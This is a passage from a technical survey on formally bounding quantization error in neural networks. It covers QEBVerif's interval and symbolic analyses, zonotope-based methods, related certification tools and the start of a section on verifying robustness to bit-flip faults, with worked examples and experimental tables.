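QEBVerif next computes how the activation functions change these differences. The original neuron may be always active, always inactive or unstable. The quantized neuron has six cases: its range may lie below 0, between 0 and the upper limit, or above the limit, or it may contain only the lower kink, only the upper kink, or both. This makes 3 × 6 = 18 combinations, compared with nine for two ReLU networks, and Zhang and colleagues prove a rule for each of the 18. Three of these rules serve as examples, where t = C/2^(F_h) is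 the upper limit on the original scale, here 3.75.

- **Both neurons are always active and the quantized one stays below t.** Neither activation function has any effect, so the difference interval stays the same.
- **The original neuron is unstable, and the quantized neuron's range contains 0 but not t.** Both neurons then apply a ReLU, which can shrink a difference but never enlarge it or reverse its sign. The difference also can't exceed the largest value of the quantized neuron or fall below minus the largest value of the original. The new lower bound is the larger of the old one and minus the original's maximum. The new upper bound is the smaller of the old one and the quantized neuron's maximum. If all the old differences have the same sign, the end nearer to 0 becomes 0.
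- **The original neuron is always active, and the quantized one is always positive but may exceed t.** The new difference is the smaller of d and t − v. Suppose both pre-activations range from 3 to 5 and differ by at most 0.2. At v = 5 the clamp reduces the quantized value to 3.75, so the difference interval grows from [−0.2, 0.2] to [−1.25, 0.2].

After applying the rule, QEBVerif intersects the result with the interval from subtracting the two neurons' output ranges, so a hidden neuron's difference interval is never wider than subtraction alone would give.

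In the running example, the first hidden neuron falls under the first rule and keeps its interval of [−0.194, 0.133]. The second falls under the second rule. The original neuron never exceeds 0.2, which raises the lower bound from −0.204 to −0.2. The difference of the outputs is

0.25d₁ + 0.75d₂ − 0.05h₁ + 0.05h₂

where d₁ and d₂ are now the differences of the hidden neurons and h₁ and h₂ are the original neurons. Its lower bound is −0.0486 − 0.15 − 0.046 + 0 = −0.2446, and its upper bound is 0.0333 + 0.0923 − 0.018 + 0.01 = 0.1176. **The interval variant therefore bounds the difference by [−0.2446, 0.1176].**

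### The symbolic variant

The interval variant treats the terms in its formula as independent, although they all depend on the same inputs. In the first hidden neuron, d₁ = −u₁/16, so 1.25d₁ + 0.05u₁ is −0.028u₁, but the interval variant takes the worst case of each term separately. It also adds a rounding interval at every neuron, and these intervals can't cancel in later layers.

The symbolic variant keeps the dependence on the inputs. For each pair of neurons it proceeds as follows.

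1. Back-substitute in the original network until the neuron has a lower and an upper linear form over the inputs.
2. Do the same in the quantized network, using the rules for rounding and clamping from the previous section.
3. Express both pairs of forms in the same variables. In the example, this means replacing x₁ by 15u₁ and x₂ by 15u₂.
4. Subtract opposite bounds. The lower form of the difference is the quantized lower form minus the original upper form, and the upper form is the quantized upper form minus the original lower form.
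5. Collect terms and concretize.

The result is sound because a difference is smallest when its first term is smallest and its second is largest. The procedure amounts to back-substitution on a single network that contains both networks and subtracts their outputs. It does not use difference intervals from earlier layers.

For the first hidden neuron, the quantized lower form is 1.1719u₁ − 0.2344u₂ − 0.125 on the original scale. Subtracting the original neuron's form, 1.2u₁ − 0.2u₂, gives

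−0.0281u₁ − 0.0344u₂ − 0.125

At u₁ = 0.8 and u₂ = 0.6, this is −0.168. The full interval is [−0.168, 0.107], slightly narrower than the interval variant's [−0.194, 0.133]. For the second hidden neuron, the symbolic variant gives [−0.186, 0.104].

At the output, subtracting the forms gives

- a lower form of 0.0963u₁ − 0.1853u₂ − 0.1246, with minimum −0.1972
- an upper form of −0.2394u₁ + 0.1738u₂ + 0.1960, with maximum 0.2045

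| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | −0.1522 | 0.0020 | 0.154 | 0.1522 |
| Subtracting output intervals | −0.2642 | 0.3295 | 0.594 | 0.3295 |
| Interval variant | −0.2446 | 0.1176 | 0.362 | 0.2446 |
| Symbolic variant | −0.1972 | 0.2045 | 0.402 | 0.2045 |

The symbolic variant's interval is wider than the interval variant's, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But an error bound depends only on the largest absolute value in the interval, which is smaller for the symbolic variant. It can therefore prove, for example, an error bound of 0.22 that the interval variant cannot.

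The loose upper bound of 0.2045 comes from the input (6, 9), where the true difference is 0.0020. Most of the excess, 0.14, arises in the second hidden neuron of the original network, whose true value there is 0.2 but whose lower form is 0. The quantized neuron's upper form stays close to its true value, so the bounds allow a large difference between two neurons that nearly agree. The interval variant avoids this error because its rule treats the two neurons together and limits their difference to at most 0.123.

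Since both variants are sound, an analysis can intersect their intervals, which gives [−0.1972, 0.1176]. Using the symbolic intervals for the hidden neurons and the interval formula for the output would lower the upper bound further, to 0.0970. Zhang and colleagues report neither combination.

### Misprints that matter to an implementer

The preprint's formulas contain several apparent errors, although the difference intervals in its worked example are correct.

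- The general formula for the upper bound of the symbolic difference uses the quantized neuron's lower form. It needs the upper form, as in the worked example.
- The conversion between integer and real inputs uses the largest value of a hidden neuron instead of the largest input. Both are 15 in the example, which hides the mistake. In the experiments, inputs have 8 bits and hidden neurons have 4 to 10, so the two usually differ.
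- The worked example gives the original network's output weights as 1 and 3, but calculates with the correct values of 0.3 and 0.7.

An error in the listing of the activation rules is more serious because it makes the analysis unsound. It affects the case where the original neuron is always active and the quantized neuron may fall below 0 but never exceeds t. The listing keeps the lower bound of the difference from falling below the negative of the original neuron's minimum, but it should use the negative of the maximum. Suppose the original neuron ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, the quantized neuron ranges from −0.1 to 0.2, and their difference is at least −0.2. If the original value is 0.3 and the quantized value is 0.1, the difference is −0.2, but the printed rule gives a lower bound of −0.1. The proof in the appendix uses the correct rule.

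### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues compared both variants with plain subtraction on ACAS Xu networks and MNIST classifiers. The ACAS Xu networks are small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers and 300 hidden neurons in total. The largest MNIST classifier had four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. The networks had between 310 and 4,890 neurons, including inputs and outputs. Weights and hidden neurons used 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits, and inputs always used 8.

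Each task was to prove an error bound for a network over an input region. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, five input points and five error bounds (0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4) gave 25 tasks per radius. The table shows how many tasks plain subtraction proved, then how many the symbolic variant proved.

| Radius | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 / 0 | 5 / 10 | 0 / 24 | 0 / 25 |
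| 6 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 22 |
| 13 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 9 |
| 19 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |
| 26 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 |

The interval variant proved the same number of tasks as plain subtraction in every cell, and its output intervals were almost identical. So computing differences layer by layer barely helped on these deep networks when the differences were plain intervals.

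The MNIST experiments used 30 images, a radius of 3 and error bounds of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives 150 tasks for each network and precision. Here the three numbers are for plain subtraction, the interval variant and the symbolic variant.

| Hidden layers × neurons | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 61 / 63 / 88 | 66 / 115 / 130 | 64 / 135 / 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 0 / 0 / 49 | 0 / 14 / 88 | 0 / 66 / 108 |
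| 3 × 100 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 70 | 0 / 0 / 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 2 / 2 / 35 | 1 / 5 / 102 | 1 / 50 / 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 22 | 0 / 0 / 27 |

The interval variant is useful on networks with one or two hidden layers, where it can match the symbolic variant at 8 bits, but it proves no tasks on the networks with three or four. The symbolic variant proves some tasks on these deeper networks, though fewer than a fifth on the largest. On that network at 4 bits, the symbolic variant took 310 seconds per task, compared with 123 seconds for the other two methods.

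Some of the 25 or 150 error bounds may be false, so these counts don't measure how many true bounds the methods missed. QEBVerif passes unproved tasks to an exact solver, but the tables cover only the difference analysis. Plain subtraction also uses integer intervals for the quantized network, while the symbolic variant uses linear forms, so some of the symbolic variant's advantage may come from better bounds on that network rather than from its analysis of the difference. A fairer baseline would compute both networks' output intervals from linear bounds and then subtract them.

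### The reversal at 4 bits

On ACAS Xu at 4 bits, the symbolic variant proved no tasks, while plain subtraction proved 15 at radius 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the growth of the rounding slack. At 4 bits, the analysis adds half a unit of slack, or 0.125 on the original scale, in each of the six hidden layers. The tasks require error bounds between 0.05 and 0.4.

The interval widths support this explanation for the symbolic variant's slack, which integer intervals do not add. At 4 bits, the symbolic variant's output interval averaged 145.7 wide at radius 3 and 150.2 at radius 6. Doubling the radius barely changed the width, so the size of the region cannot be the main cause. At 10 bits and radius 3, the average width was 0.01.

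Plain subtraction, by contrast, gave wider bounds as precision rose. At radius 3, their average width was 0.70 at 4 bits and 3.67 at 10 bits. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. A likely reason is that the 4-bit step of 0.25 is coarse enough for many narrow intervals to round to a single value, which stops the intervals from growing in later layers.

Both output intervals are sound, so QEBVerif could have partly avoided the failure at 4 bits by intersecting them, as it already does for hidden neurons. It would then have proved at least the 15 tasks that subtraction proved. The reversal did not occur on MNIST, where the networks have at most four hidden layers and the error bounds are larger.

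### Why large regions defeat both variants

At radius 26 on ACAS Xu with 8 bits, the symbolic variant's average width was 209.6, wider than plain subtraction's 190.0. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the original network, whose DeepPoly bounds loosen with depth and region size. The clamp keeps quantized hidden neurons between 0 and about 4 in these experiments, so most of the width of the difference comes from the original network. Plain subtraction gave nearly the same average width at 4 bits (186.6) as at 10 bits (190.1), which fits this explanation.

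Adding bits does not help here, because the imprecision comes from the bounds on the real-valued network. Tighter ReLU relaxations or smaller input regions would address it more directly. The next section describes how Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes for the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether smaller quantization error is associated with greater robustness. They ran the complete tool, including the solver, on the MNIST network with one hidden layer, using 30 images and three radii. The 8-bit version had smaller errors than the 4-bit version and was more robust. As the radius grew, the 8-bit version's error hardly changed, while the 4-bit version's error increased and its robustness fell. They suggest using the error bound to choose a precision. Testing one architecture at two precisions provides only weak support for this suggestion, since lower precision could worsen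 both measures without one predicting the other.

### Guaranteeing the same class

If quantization changes every score by at most ε, the quantized network predicts the same class as the original whenever the original's highest score leads by at least 2ε. Close to a decision boundary, the lead is smaller than 2ε, so the bound can't determine whether the predicted class changes. Bounding only the predicted class's score is not enough, because another score may rise above it.

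*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) handles these cases while the network is running. It illustrates how quantization can change a classification, using a small 4-bit network with a scale factor of 1/15. For the input (0.7, 0), the original network's first score is 0.9 · 0.7 − 0.63 = 0 and its second is 0.01, so the second class wins. Quantization changes the input 0.7 to 11/15 and the weight 0.9 to 14/15. The first score becomes 0.054, which rounds to 1/15, or about 0.067, and the first class wins.

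The CoMPAQt algorithm considers every possible input instead of a box around one of them. It computes an upper bound on the confidence that the quantized network can have when it disagrees with the original. If the quantized network's confidence on a new input is above that bound, the two networks must classify it the same way. Checking this takes almost no extra work, because the quantized network has to run anyway.

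CoMPAQt finds the bound by mixed-integer programming. An 8-bit neuron's step function has 2^8 steps, too many to encode one by one, so CoMPAQt encloses them in a parallelogram and uses two Boolean variables per neuron to represent the limits of the range exactly. It also adds linear constraints between each quantized neuron and the original neuron, which serve a similar purpose to QEBVerif's difference intervals.

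If the confidence is too low, a correction mechanism is used. One such mechanism runs networks of increasing precision until one produces a classification that must agree with the original's, which guarantees the original network's class for every input. In tests on MNIST, ACAS Xu and tabular data, it reduced computation by a factor of 3.8 compared with the original network. Ordinary quantized networks reduced it by a further factor of 1.4, but did not always agree with the original even on the test data.

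The other mechanism uses several low-precision networks and warns the user if none of them can determine the class. It agreed with the original network on 99.994% of test inputs, but this does not guarantee the same rate on other inputs.

The guarantee applies to the complete system, which must store several networks, not to any single quantized network. It also does not limit how much the scores differ. If the original network misclassifies an input, the corrected system makes the same mistake.

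### Certificates for most of a region

An error bound fails if a single input in the region violates it. Li, Song and Li (2026) consider this too strict for many applications. *SimCert* instead certifies that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the region.

SimCert computes linear lower and upper bounds on the difference, layer by layer. It then treats the inputs as independent random variables and calculates the mean and variance of both bounds. From these, it derives a lower bound on the share using Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the inputs, not the variance.

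Li and colleagues give an example with one input x, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and a difference between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. For ε = 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within ±ε for at least 0.139 of the values of x, and Bernstein's inequality raises this to 0.236. The linear forms imply a true share of at least 0.778, because the upper form never exceeds 0.43 and the lower form falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −0.556. The inequalities are still useful because an exact calculation is much harder with thousands of inputs.

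Li and colleagues measured the largest radius they could certify for CIFAR-10 networks with some neurons removed, allowing 30 randomly chosen pixels to change. Requiring agreement on 99.99% of the region instead of all of it increased the radius by 9% to 20% compared with NeuroDiff.

These networks were pruned, so the results provide little evidence about low-bit arithmetic. SimCert's formulas account for the change in the weights but not for the rounding or clamping of neurons, which a certificate for a fully quantized network would also have to cover. The guarantee is also weaker against an attacker, who can search for the remaining 0.01% of inputs.

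## Zonotopes that treat rounding and clamping as one step

QEBVerif's linear bounds treat rounding, ReLU and the upper limit as separate operations, and each adds its own error. Debbas and colleagues also bound quantization error, but they use zonotopes, which need no back-substitution, and handle all three operations with a single rule.

### One linear form per neuron

A zonotope writes every neuron as a linear form over shared noise symbols:

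c + g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + gₘεₘ

Each symbol ε can take any value from −1 to 1. The constant c is the centre of the neuron's range, which extends |g₁| + … + |gₘ| on either side. Together the symbols range over an m-dimensional hypercube, and *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a zonotope as the "shadow" of such a hypercube.

In the running example, the inputs are x₁ = 9 + 3ε₁ and x₂ = 6 + 3ε₂. Substituting them into the two pre-activations gives

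- a₁ = 2.4375 + 0.9375ε₁ − 0.1875ε₂
- a₂ = −0.5625 − 0.5625ε₁ + 0.5625ε₂

A weighted sum of linear forms is another linear form, so this step is exact. The ranges, 1.3125 to 3.5625 and −1.6875 to 0.5625, follow from the coefficients.

A non-linear function needs an approximation. The analysis encloses its graph between two parallel lines and writes the output as

h = λa + μ + ρε

where λ is the slope, μ the offset, ρ half the vertical distance between the lines, and ε a new noise symbol. For an unstable ReLU whose input ranges from l to u, the slope is u/(u − l). The upper line is the same as DeepPoly's, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced, is the best-known analysis of this type for real-valued networks.

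### What the parallel lines gain and lose

Every form already refers to the inputs, so the analysis can compute a neuron's range directly as soon as it reaches that neuron. DeepPoly instead has to substitute back from every layer, which takes a lot of time and memory, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020).

Zonotopes also preserve cancellation between neurons, unlike separate lower and upper forms carried forward. If two neurons read the same rounded value, each neuron's affine form contains the same symbol for the rounding error, so subtracting one neuron from the other can cancel it.

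However, the number of symbols grows with depth. In a real-valued network only unstable neurons need a new symbol, but in a quantized network almost every neuron needs one because it rounds. With n neurons in each of L layers, the last layers have up to about n · L symbols, and the total work is on the order of n³ · L². DeepPoly's worst case is of the same order, so a zonotope isn't necessarily faster on a deep quantized network.

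Zonotopes lose precision because their upper and lower lines must be parallel. DeepPoly can combine a sloped upper line with the lower bound h ≥ 0. A zonotope with the same upper line needs a lower line with the same slope, so it can include negative values for a neuron that is never negative.

### The six cases

A quantized neuron computes clamp(round(a), 0, C). Debbas and colleagues enclose this combined staircase function directly. Enclosing the rounding first and the clamp afterwards would add a noise symbol for each operation, and the second approximation would start from a range that the first had already widened. For a pre-activation between l and u, they distinguish six cases.

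1. If u ≤ −½, the output is always 0.
2. If l ≥ C + ½, the output is always C.
3. If the range lies between −½ and C + ½, only rounding matters. When both ends round to the same integer, the output is that integer. Otherwise the slope is 1, the offset 0 and the radius ½.
4. If the range crosses both −½ and C + ½, the slope is the smaller of C/(u − ½) and C/(C − l − ½).
5. If it crosses only −½, the slope is k/(k − l − ½), where k = round(u).
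6. If it crosses only C + ½, the slope is (C − j)/(u − j − ½), where j = round(l). This is the mirror image of case 5.

The thresholds are half a unit outside the clamp's limits because a value of −0.4 still rounds to 0. A pre-activation that ranges from −0.4 to 6 therefore belongs to case 3 and needs no relaxation for ReLU, even without whole-number tightening.

The rule for constant outputs depends on how the network rounds ties. Debbas and colleagues round ties to the nearest even integer, so a range from 1.6 to 2.5 gives the constant 2. A network that rounds ties up would output 3 at 2.5, and their analysis would miss that value.

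### Deriving the rule for the lower threshold

Case 5 shows how the parameters arise. The output is 0 until a = ½ and then rises in steps to k. For a given slope λ between 0 and 1, the tightest bounding lines are λa plus the largest value of h − λa and λa plus the smallest.

On each step h is constant, so h − λa falls from the step's left end to its right end. The largest value must therefore be at the left end of a step. There are two candidates:

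- −λl, at the left end of the whole range
- k − λ(k − ½), at the left end of the highest step

The intermediate steps never exceed the highest one because λ is at most 1. For the same reason, the smallest value is at the right end of the zero step, a = ½, where it equals −λ/2. The vertical distance between the lines is therefore

max(−λl, k − λ(k − ½)) + λ/2

When the first candidate is larger, the distance grows with λ. When the second is larger, the distance equals k − λ(k − 1), which falls as λ grows, or stays constant if k = 1. The minimum is where the candidates are equal:

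λ = k / (k − l − ½)

The upper line then passes through (l, 0) and (k − ½, k), and the lower line through (½, 0). Taking half the sum and half the difference of the two line constants gives

- offset μ = −λ(l + ½)/2
- radius ρ = λ(½ − l)/2

The joint rule helps most when the range contains both kinks. For the earlier neuron, with C = 15 and a pre-activation between −15 and 30, the separate rules produce lines 16.2 apart once rounding is included. The joint rule, in case 4, produces lines 7.9 apart with a slope of 0.508. Without rounding, the closest parallel lines around the clamp would be 7.5 apart, so rounding adds only about 0.4.

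### What the optimality theorem covers

Debbas and colleagues prove that their rule is sound in all six cases and that no other pair of parallel lines with a non-negative slope is closer together. The theorem applies to one neuron with a given range. It doesn't guarantee that the range is tight or that the bounds on the network's output are the tightest possible. It also doesn't show how parallel lines compare with pairs of different slopes, such as DeepPoly's.

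The best slope is also not always unique. If k = 1, as for the second hidden neuron of the running example, the distance is 1 for every slope from 0 up to the one the rule selects. These slopes are equally good under the theorem but can give different output bounds.

A second theorem, which also applies to one neuron at a time, covers constrained zonotopes, which add linear inequalities to the two lines. With up to four inequalities per neuron, the enclosed region is the convex hull of the staircase over the given range, the smallest convex set that contains that part of the staircase. Debbas and colleagues use only two inequalities per neuron in their main experiments, and this theorem doesn't apply to that version.

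### The running example

Debbas and colleagues don't work through an example, but their formulas are easy to apply to the running one. The first pre-activation lies between 1.3125 and 3.5625, which is case 3, so

h₁ = a₁ + 0.5ε₃

The second lies between −1.6875 and 0.5625, which is case 5 with k = 1. Its slope is 1/(1 + 1.6875 − 0.5) = 0.457, its offset is 0.271 and its radius is 0.5. Therefore

h₂ = 0.457a₂ + 0.271 + 0.5ε₄ = 0.014 − 0.257ε₁ + 0.257ε₂ + 0.5ε₄

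Inserting both forms into the output, y = 0.25h₁ + 0.75h₂, gives

y = 0.620 + 0.042ε₁ + 0.146ε₂ + 0.125ε₃ + 0.375ε₄

The coefficients of the noise symbols add up to 0.6875, so **the zonotope bounds the output by −0.067 and 1.308**.

| Analysis | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact range | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds, separate rules | 0.203 | 1.443 | 1.240 |
| Zonotope, separate rules | 0.036 | 1.443 | 1.407 |
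| Zonotope, joint rule | −0.067 | 1.308 | 1.375 |
| Constrained zonotope, joint rule | 0.25 | 1.308 | 1.058 |

The improvement in the upper bound comes entirely from the second neuron. Both the linear bounds and the joint rule reach their maximum at the input (12, 9), where a₂ = −0.5625 and the true value of h₂ is 0. The separate rules widen the range of a₂ by half a unit before drawing the ReLU line, which allows h₂ to reach 0.695. The joint rule draws its line through the staircase's corners (−1.6875, 0) and (0.5, 1), which limits h₂ to 0.514. Multiplying the difference by the output weight of 0.75 gives the improvement of 0.135.

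The zonotope's lower bound is worse because its parallel lower line falls to −1 at the left end of the range, while the linear bounds use h₂ ≥ 0. The zonotope's minimum is at (6, 3), where the lower line is at −0.486, which subtracts 0.364 from the output.

Comparing the joint rule with the separate rules inside a zonotope isolates its effect. The joint rule reduces the width of the output interval slightly, from 1.407 to 1.375, but its lower bound is worse by about 0.10. A slope of 1/9 for h₂, which is equally good under the theorem, would have avoided this. The output interval would then be 0.208 to 1.583, which has the same width as with the original slope but a tighter lower bound and a looser upper bound. Running the analysis with both slopes and intersecting the results would give 0.208 to 1.308.

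### Adding constraints

Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, removed the symmetry of zonotopes by adding linear equations that the noise symbols must satisfy. They did this for problems in state estimation and fault detection. With such constraints, a zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope, as *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) notes. The verifier described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) also uses such constraints, and Debbas and colleagues adopt its version with inequalities.

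For a quantized neuron, the two inequalities keep the output between the rounded and clamped ends of its range. In the example they are 1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1. Written in noise symbols, h₂ ≥ 0 becomes

0.014 − 0.257ε₁ + 0.257ε₂ + 0.5ε₄ ≥ 0

This excludes the combinations of symbol values that made h₂ negative. The output is now at least 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0 = 0.25, the exact minimum. The upper bound stays at 1.308 because the symbol values that produce it satisfy all the constraints, with h₁ = 3.69 and h₂ = 0.51. Using the full convex hull of each neuron doesn't lower it. The bound is still 0.308 above the exact maximum, so the best convex description of each neuron separately can still give a loose bound on the network.

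Adding up coefficients no longer gives the tightest range, since the symbols can't vary independently. Finding that range requires solving a linear program, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints. Debbas and colleagues solve one for each bound of each network output, with a limit of two seconds. If the solver runs out of time, they use the plain zonotope's bound, which is looser but still sound. They solve only at the end, using the constraints from all layers, so the constraints apparently don't tighten the ranges that determine the cases and slopes in hidden layers.

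*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* warns that such solvers scale poorly as networks grow and constraints accumulate. The paper reformulates the problem with a non-negative multiplier for each constraint. A multiplier of 0.25 for h₁ ≥ 1 and 0.75 for h₂ ≥ 0 illustrates the principle:

y − 0.25(h₁ − 1) − 0.75h₂ = 0.25

The subtracted terms are never negative, so y is at least 0.25. Any other non-negative multipliers also give a valid lower bound, though perhaps a looser one. A search for good multipliers can therefore stop early without making the bound unsound.

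### From output bounds to an error bound

Debbas and colleagues bound the quantization error by running one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantized one, then subtracting the outputs. The two zonotopes use different noise symbols, even for the inputs, so no symbol can cancel in the subtraction. The result is the same as subtracting the two output intervals, and adding constraints doesn't change this.

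In the running example, the constrained version bounds the original output between 0.123 and 0.327 and the quantized output between 0.0625 and 0.327 on the original scale, so their difference lies between −0.264 and 0.204. QEBVerif's symbolic variant proves a smaller error bound, with the difference between −0.197 and 0.2045, even though its bounds on the quantized network are looser.

Both networks receive the same x₁ and x₂, up to scaling, so they can share the input symbols ε₁ and ε₂. With shared symbols, the constrained zonotope bounds the difference between −0.193 and 0.138. This interval is narrower than the one from either variant of QEBVerif and gives a slightly smaller error bound than both.

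Debbas and colleagues tested shared symbols and found no such benefit. The average width over all their experiments was 361.18 with shared symbols and 361.11 with independent ones. Independent symbols did better for small regions, and shared symbols did marginally better for large ones. Their shared version must first round its real-valued inputs for the quantized network, which adds a noise symbol for each input. The running example avoids this step because its inputs are already integers. The reported averages also match the plain zonotope, so they don't show how sharing would affect the width once the constraints are added.

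Other zonotope methods do track the difference itself. The tool VeryDiff does this for pairs of real-valued networks, and *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends it to networks whose activation functions have been replaced by polynomials. On an MNIST network, the new method's verified errors were 1.21 and 1.23 times smaller than those of ZonoPoly, another extension of VeryDiff. Unlike ZonoPoly, it can take pre-activation ranges from stronger verifiers. The joint rule for quantized neurons also needs only a starting range, so it could use ranges from another analysis too.

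### The comparison with QEBVerif

Debbas and colleagues compared both kinds of zonotope with QEBVerif's symbolic variant on ten ACAS Xu networks. They used 6, 8 and 10 bits and five radii around one input point, or 150 runs per method. The table gives the average width of the error interval over all outputs, then the running time in milliseconds.

| Radius | Width, plain | Width, constrained | Width, QEBVerif | Time, plain | Time, constrained | Time, QEBVerif |
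|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 1 | 94 | 422 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 1 | 170 | 485 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 | 3 | 413 | 611 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 | 1 | 541 | 641 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 | 3 | 691 | 660 |

At radii 3 and 6, the constrained zonotope gave intervals 84% and 68% narrower than QEBVerif's and took 78% and 65% less time. From radius 13 on, QEBVerif gave narrower intervals, and at radius 26 it was also slightly faster. Averaged over all 150 runs, QEBVerif's intervals were the narrowest, at 145.3, compared with 230.0 for the constrained zonotope and 361.1 for the plain one.

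The plain zonotope also beat QEBVerif at the two smallest radii, so constraints account for only part of the advantage there. The constraints narrowed the plain zonotope's intervals by 36% to 39% at every radius. The average width differed by at most 0.011 between the complete version, with up to four inequalities per neuron, and the version with two, which was 35% to 46% faster.

The plain zonotope was nearly 300 times faster than QEBVerif on average. That difference can't be attributed to the method alone, because the zonotope code is in Julia and QEBVerif is in Python, which is usually slower. QEBVerif's time also covers its full verification routine, including linear programs, whereas the plain zonotope solves none.

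### How the result depends on precision

The advantage at small radii comes mainly from the 6-bit networks. At radius 6, the average widths were as follows.

| Total bits | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.1 | 34.3 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

At 10 bits, QEBVerif was already tighter at this radius, and the two methods gave nearly the same results at radius 3. At 6 bits, the constrained zonotope stayed tighter through radius 6 but not at radius 13. This fits the earlier finding that rounding slack accumulates in QEBVerif's linear forms and matters most at low precision. The zonotopes might therefore do even better at 4 bits, where the symbolic variant failed on ACAS Xu, but Debbas and colleagues didn't test that precision.

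The comparison also left out QEBVerif's interval variant, which avoids that slack. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, on one ACAS Xu network at 6 bits, the interval variant's average width was 1.41 at radius 3, against 2.58 for the symbolic variant, and 189.0 at radius 26, against 260.5. The comparison therefore shows that constrained zonotopes can beat the symbolic variant on coarse networks and small regions, but it does not show that they beat the better of QEBVerif's two variants.

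Width is also an imperfect measure of success. At radius 3, the constrained zonotope's intervals are 1.4 wide on average. An interval that wide extends at least 0.7 from zero on one side, so it can't prove an error bound of 0.4, the loosest that Zhang and colleagues tried on ACAS Xu. Individual runs may have given much narrower intervals, but Debbas and colleagues don't report how many error bounds their method proves. At radius 13 and above, all three methods give intervals so wide on average that their ranking matters little in practice.

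At radius 19, both zonotope widths varied by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so most of the width probably comes from the original network, as it did for QEBVerif on large regions. A zonotope must also bound that network's ReLUs between parallel lines, so DeepPoly may give tighter bounds for it. The two networks share no symbols, so one could subtract DeepPoly's interval for the original network from the zonotope's interval for the quantized network and still get a sound result.

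Debbas and colleagues instead suggest choosing between constrained zonotopes and QEBVerif by the size of the region, and using plain zonotopes for large models or quick screening. They compare only single-pass analyses, and they acknowledge that the full QEBVerif tool is more precise but much slower because it continues with an exact solver. They propose adding a similar second stage to their own method, possibly with hybrid zonotopes, which use binary variables to represent each ReLU exactly.

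## Linear bounds when a stored weight may be corrupted

The analyses so far treat the weights as known constants and only the inputs as uncertain. But each quantized weight occupies a few bits of memory, and a hardware fault or an attacker can change one of those bits. A proof about the original weights then no longer applies to the network that runs. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region and every permitted corruption.

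The permitted corruptions depend on how many parameters may change and how many bits may flip in each. BFAVerifier allows up to n bit flips in one parameter, which can be a weight or a bias. It assumes a simpler quantized network than QEBVerif does. Only the parameters are integers, and the neurons use floating-point arithmetic with an ordinary ReLU, so the published rules don't cover rounding or clamping.

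### What a flipped bit does to a weight

Computers usually store signed integers in two's complement. The leading bit of a Q-bit number, called the sign bit, counts as −2^(Q−1), and the others count as ordinary powers of two. In four bits, 5 is 0101, and flipping one bit gives 4 (0100), 7 (0111), 1 (0001) or −3 (1101). Flipping the sign bit changes the value the most, by 8 here. In an 8-bit number it changes the value by 128, which turns 85 into −43.

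Corrupting a 4-bit weight does bounded damage, because every 4-bit pattern represents a number from −8 to 7. Floating-point weights have no comparable limit, and flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 · 2^124. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing is more useful than proof for floating-point networks because attacks on them nearly always succeed.

Verifying each corrupted network separately is possible in principle, but there are many of them. A network with K parameters of Q bits has

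K · (C(Q,1) + … + C(Q,n))

corrupted versions, where C(Q,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of Q. With 8 bits and up to four flips, that is 162 versions per parameter. A classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has about 109,700 parameters, so it has almost 18 million corrupted versions.

### Why an unknown weight breaks linearity

Back-substitution needs weighted sums with known coefficients. If a weight w can be anything from 1 to 7 and a neuron h anything from 0 to 4, their product is not linear in w and h. The product is 0 at w = 1 and h = 0, and 28 at w = 7 and h = 4. Halfway between these points, at w = 4 and h = 2, it is 8, whereas a linear function would give 14.

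*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that unknown parameters also make exact verification harder. With fixed weights, a property of a ReLU network is a statement in linear arithmetic. When the parameters can vary continuously, each neuron multiplies unknowns, and exact verification becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This remains true even when every neuron computes the identity function and every parameter can vary only within a tiny interval.

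BFAVerifier's problem is easier because one parameter changes and has finitely many possible values. Fixing the value leaves an ordinary verification problem.

### How SymPoly restores linear bounds

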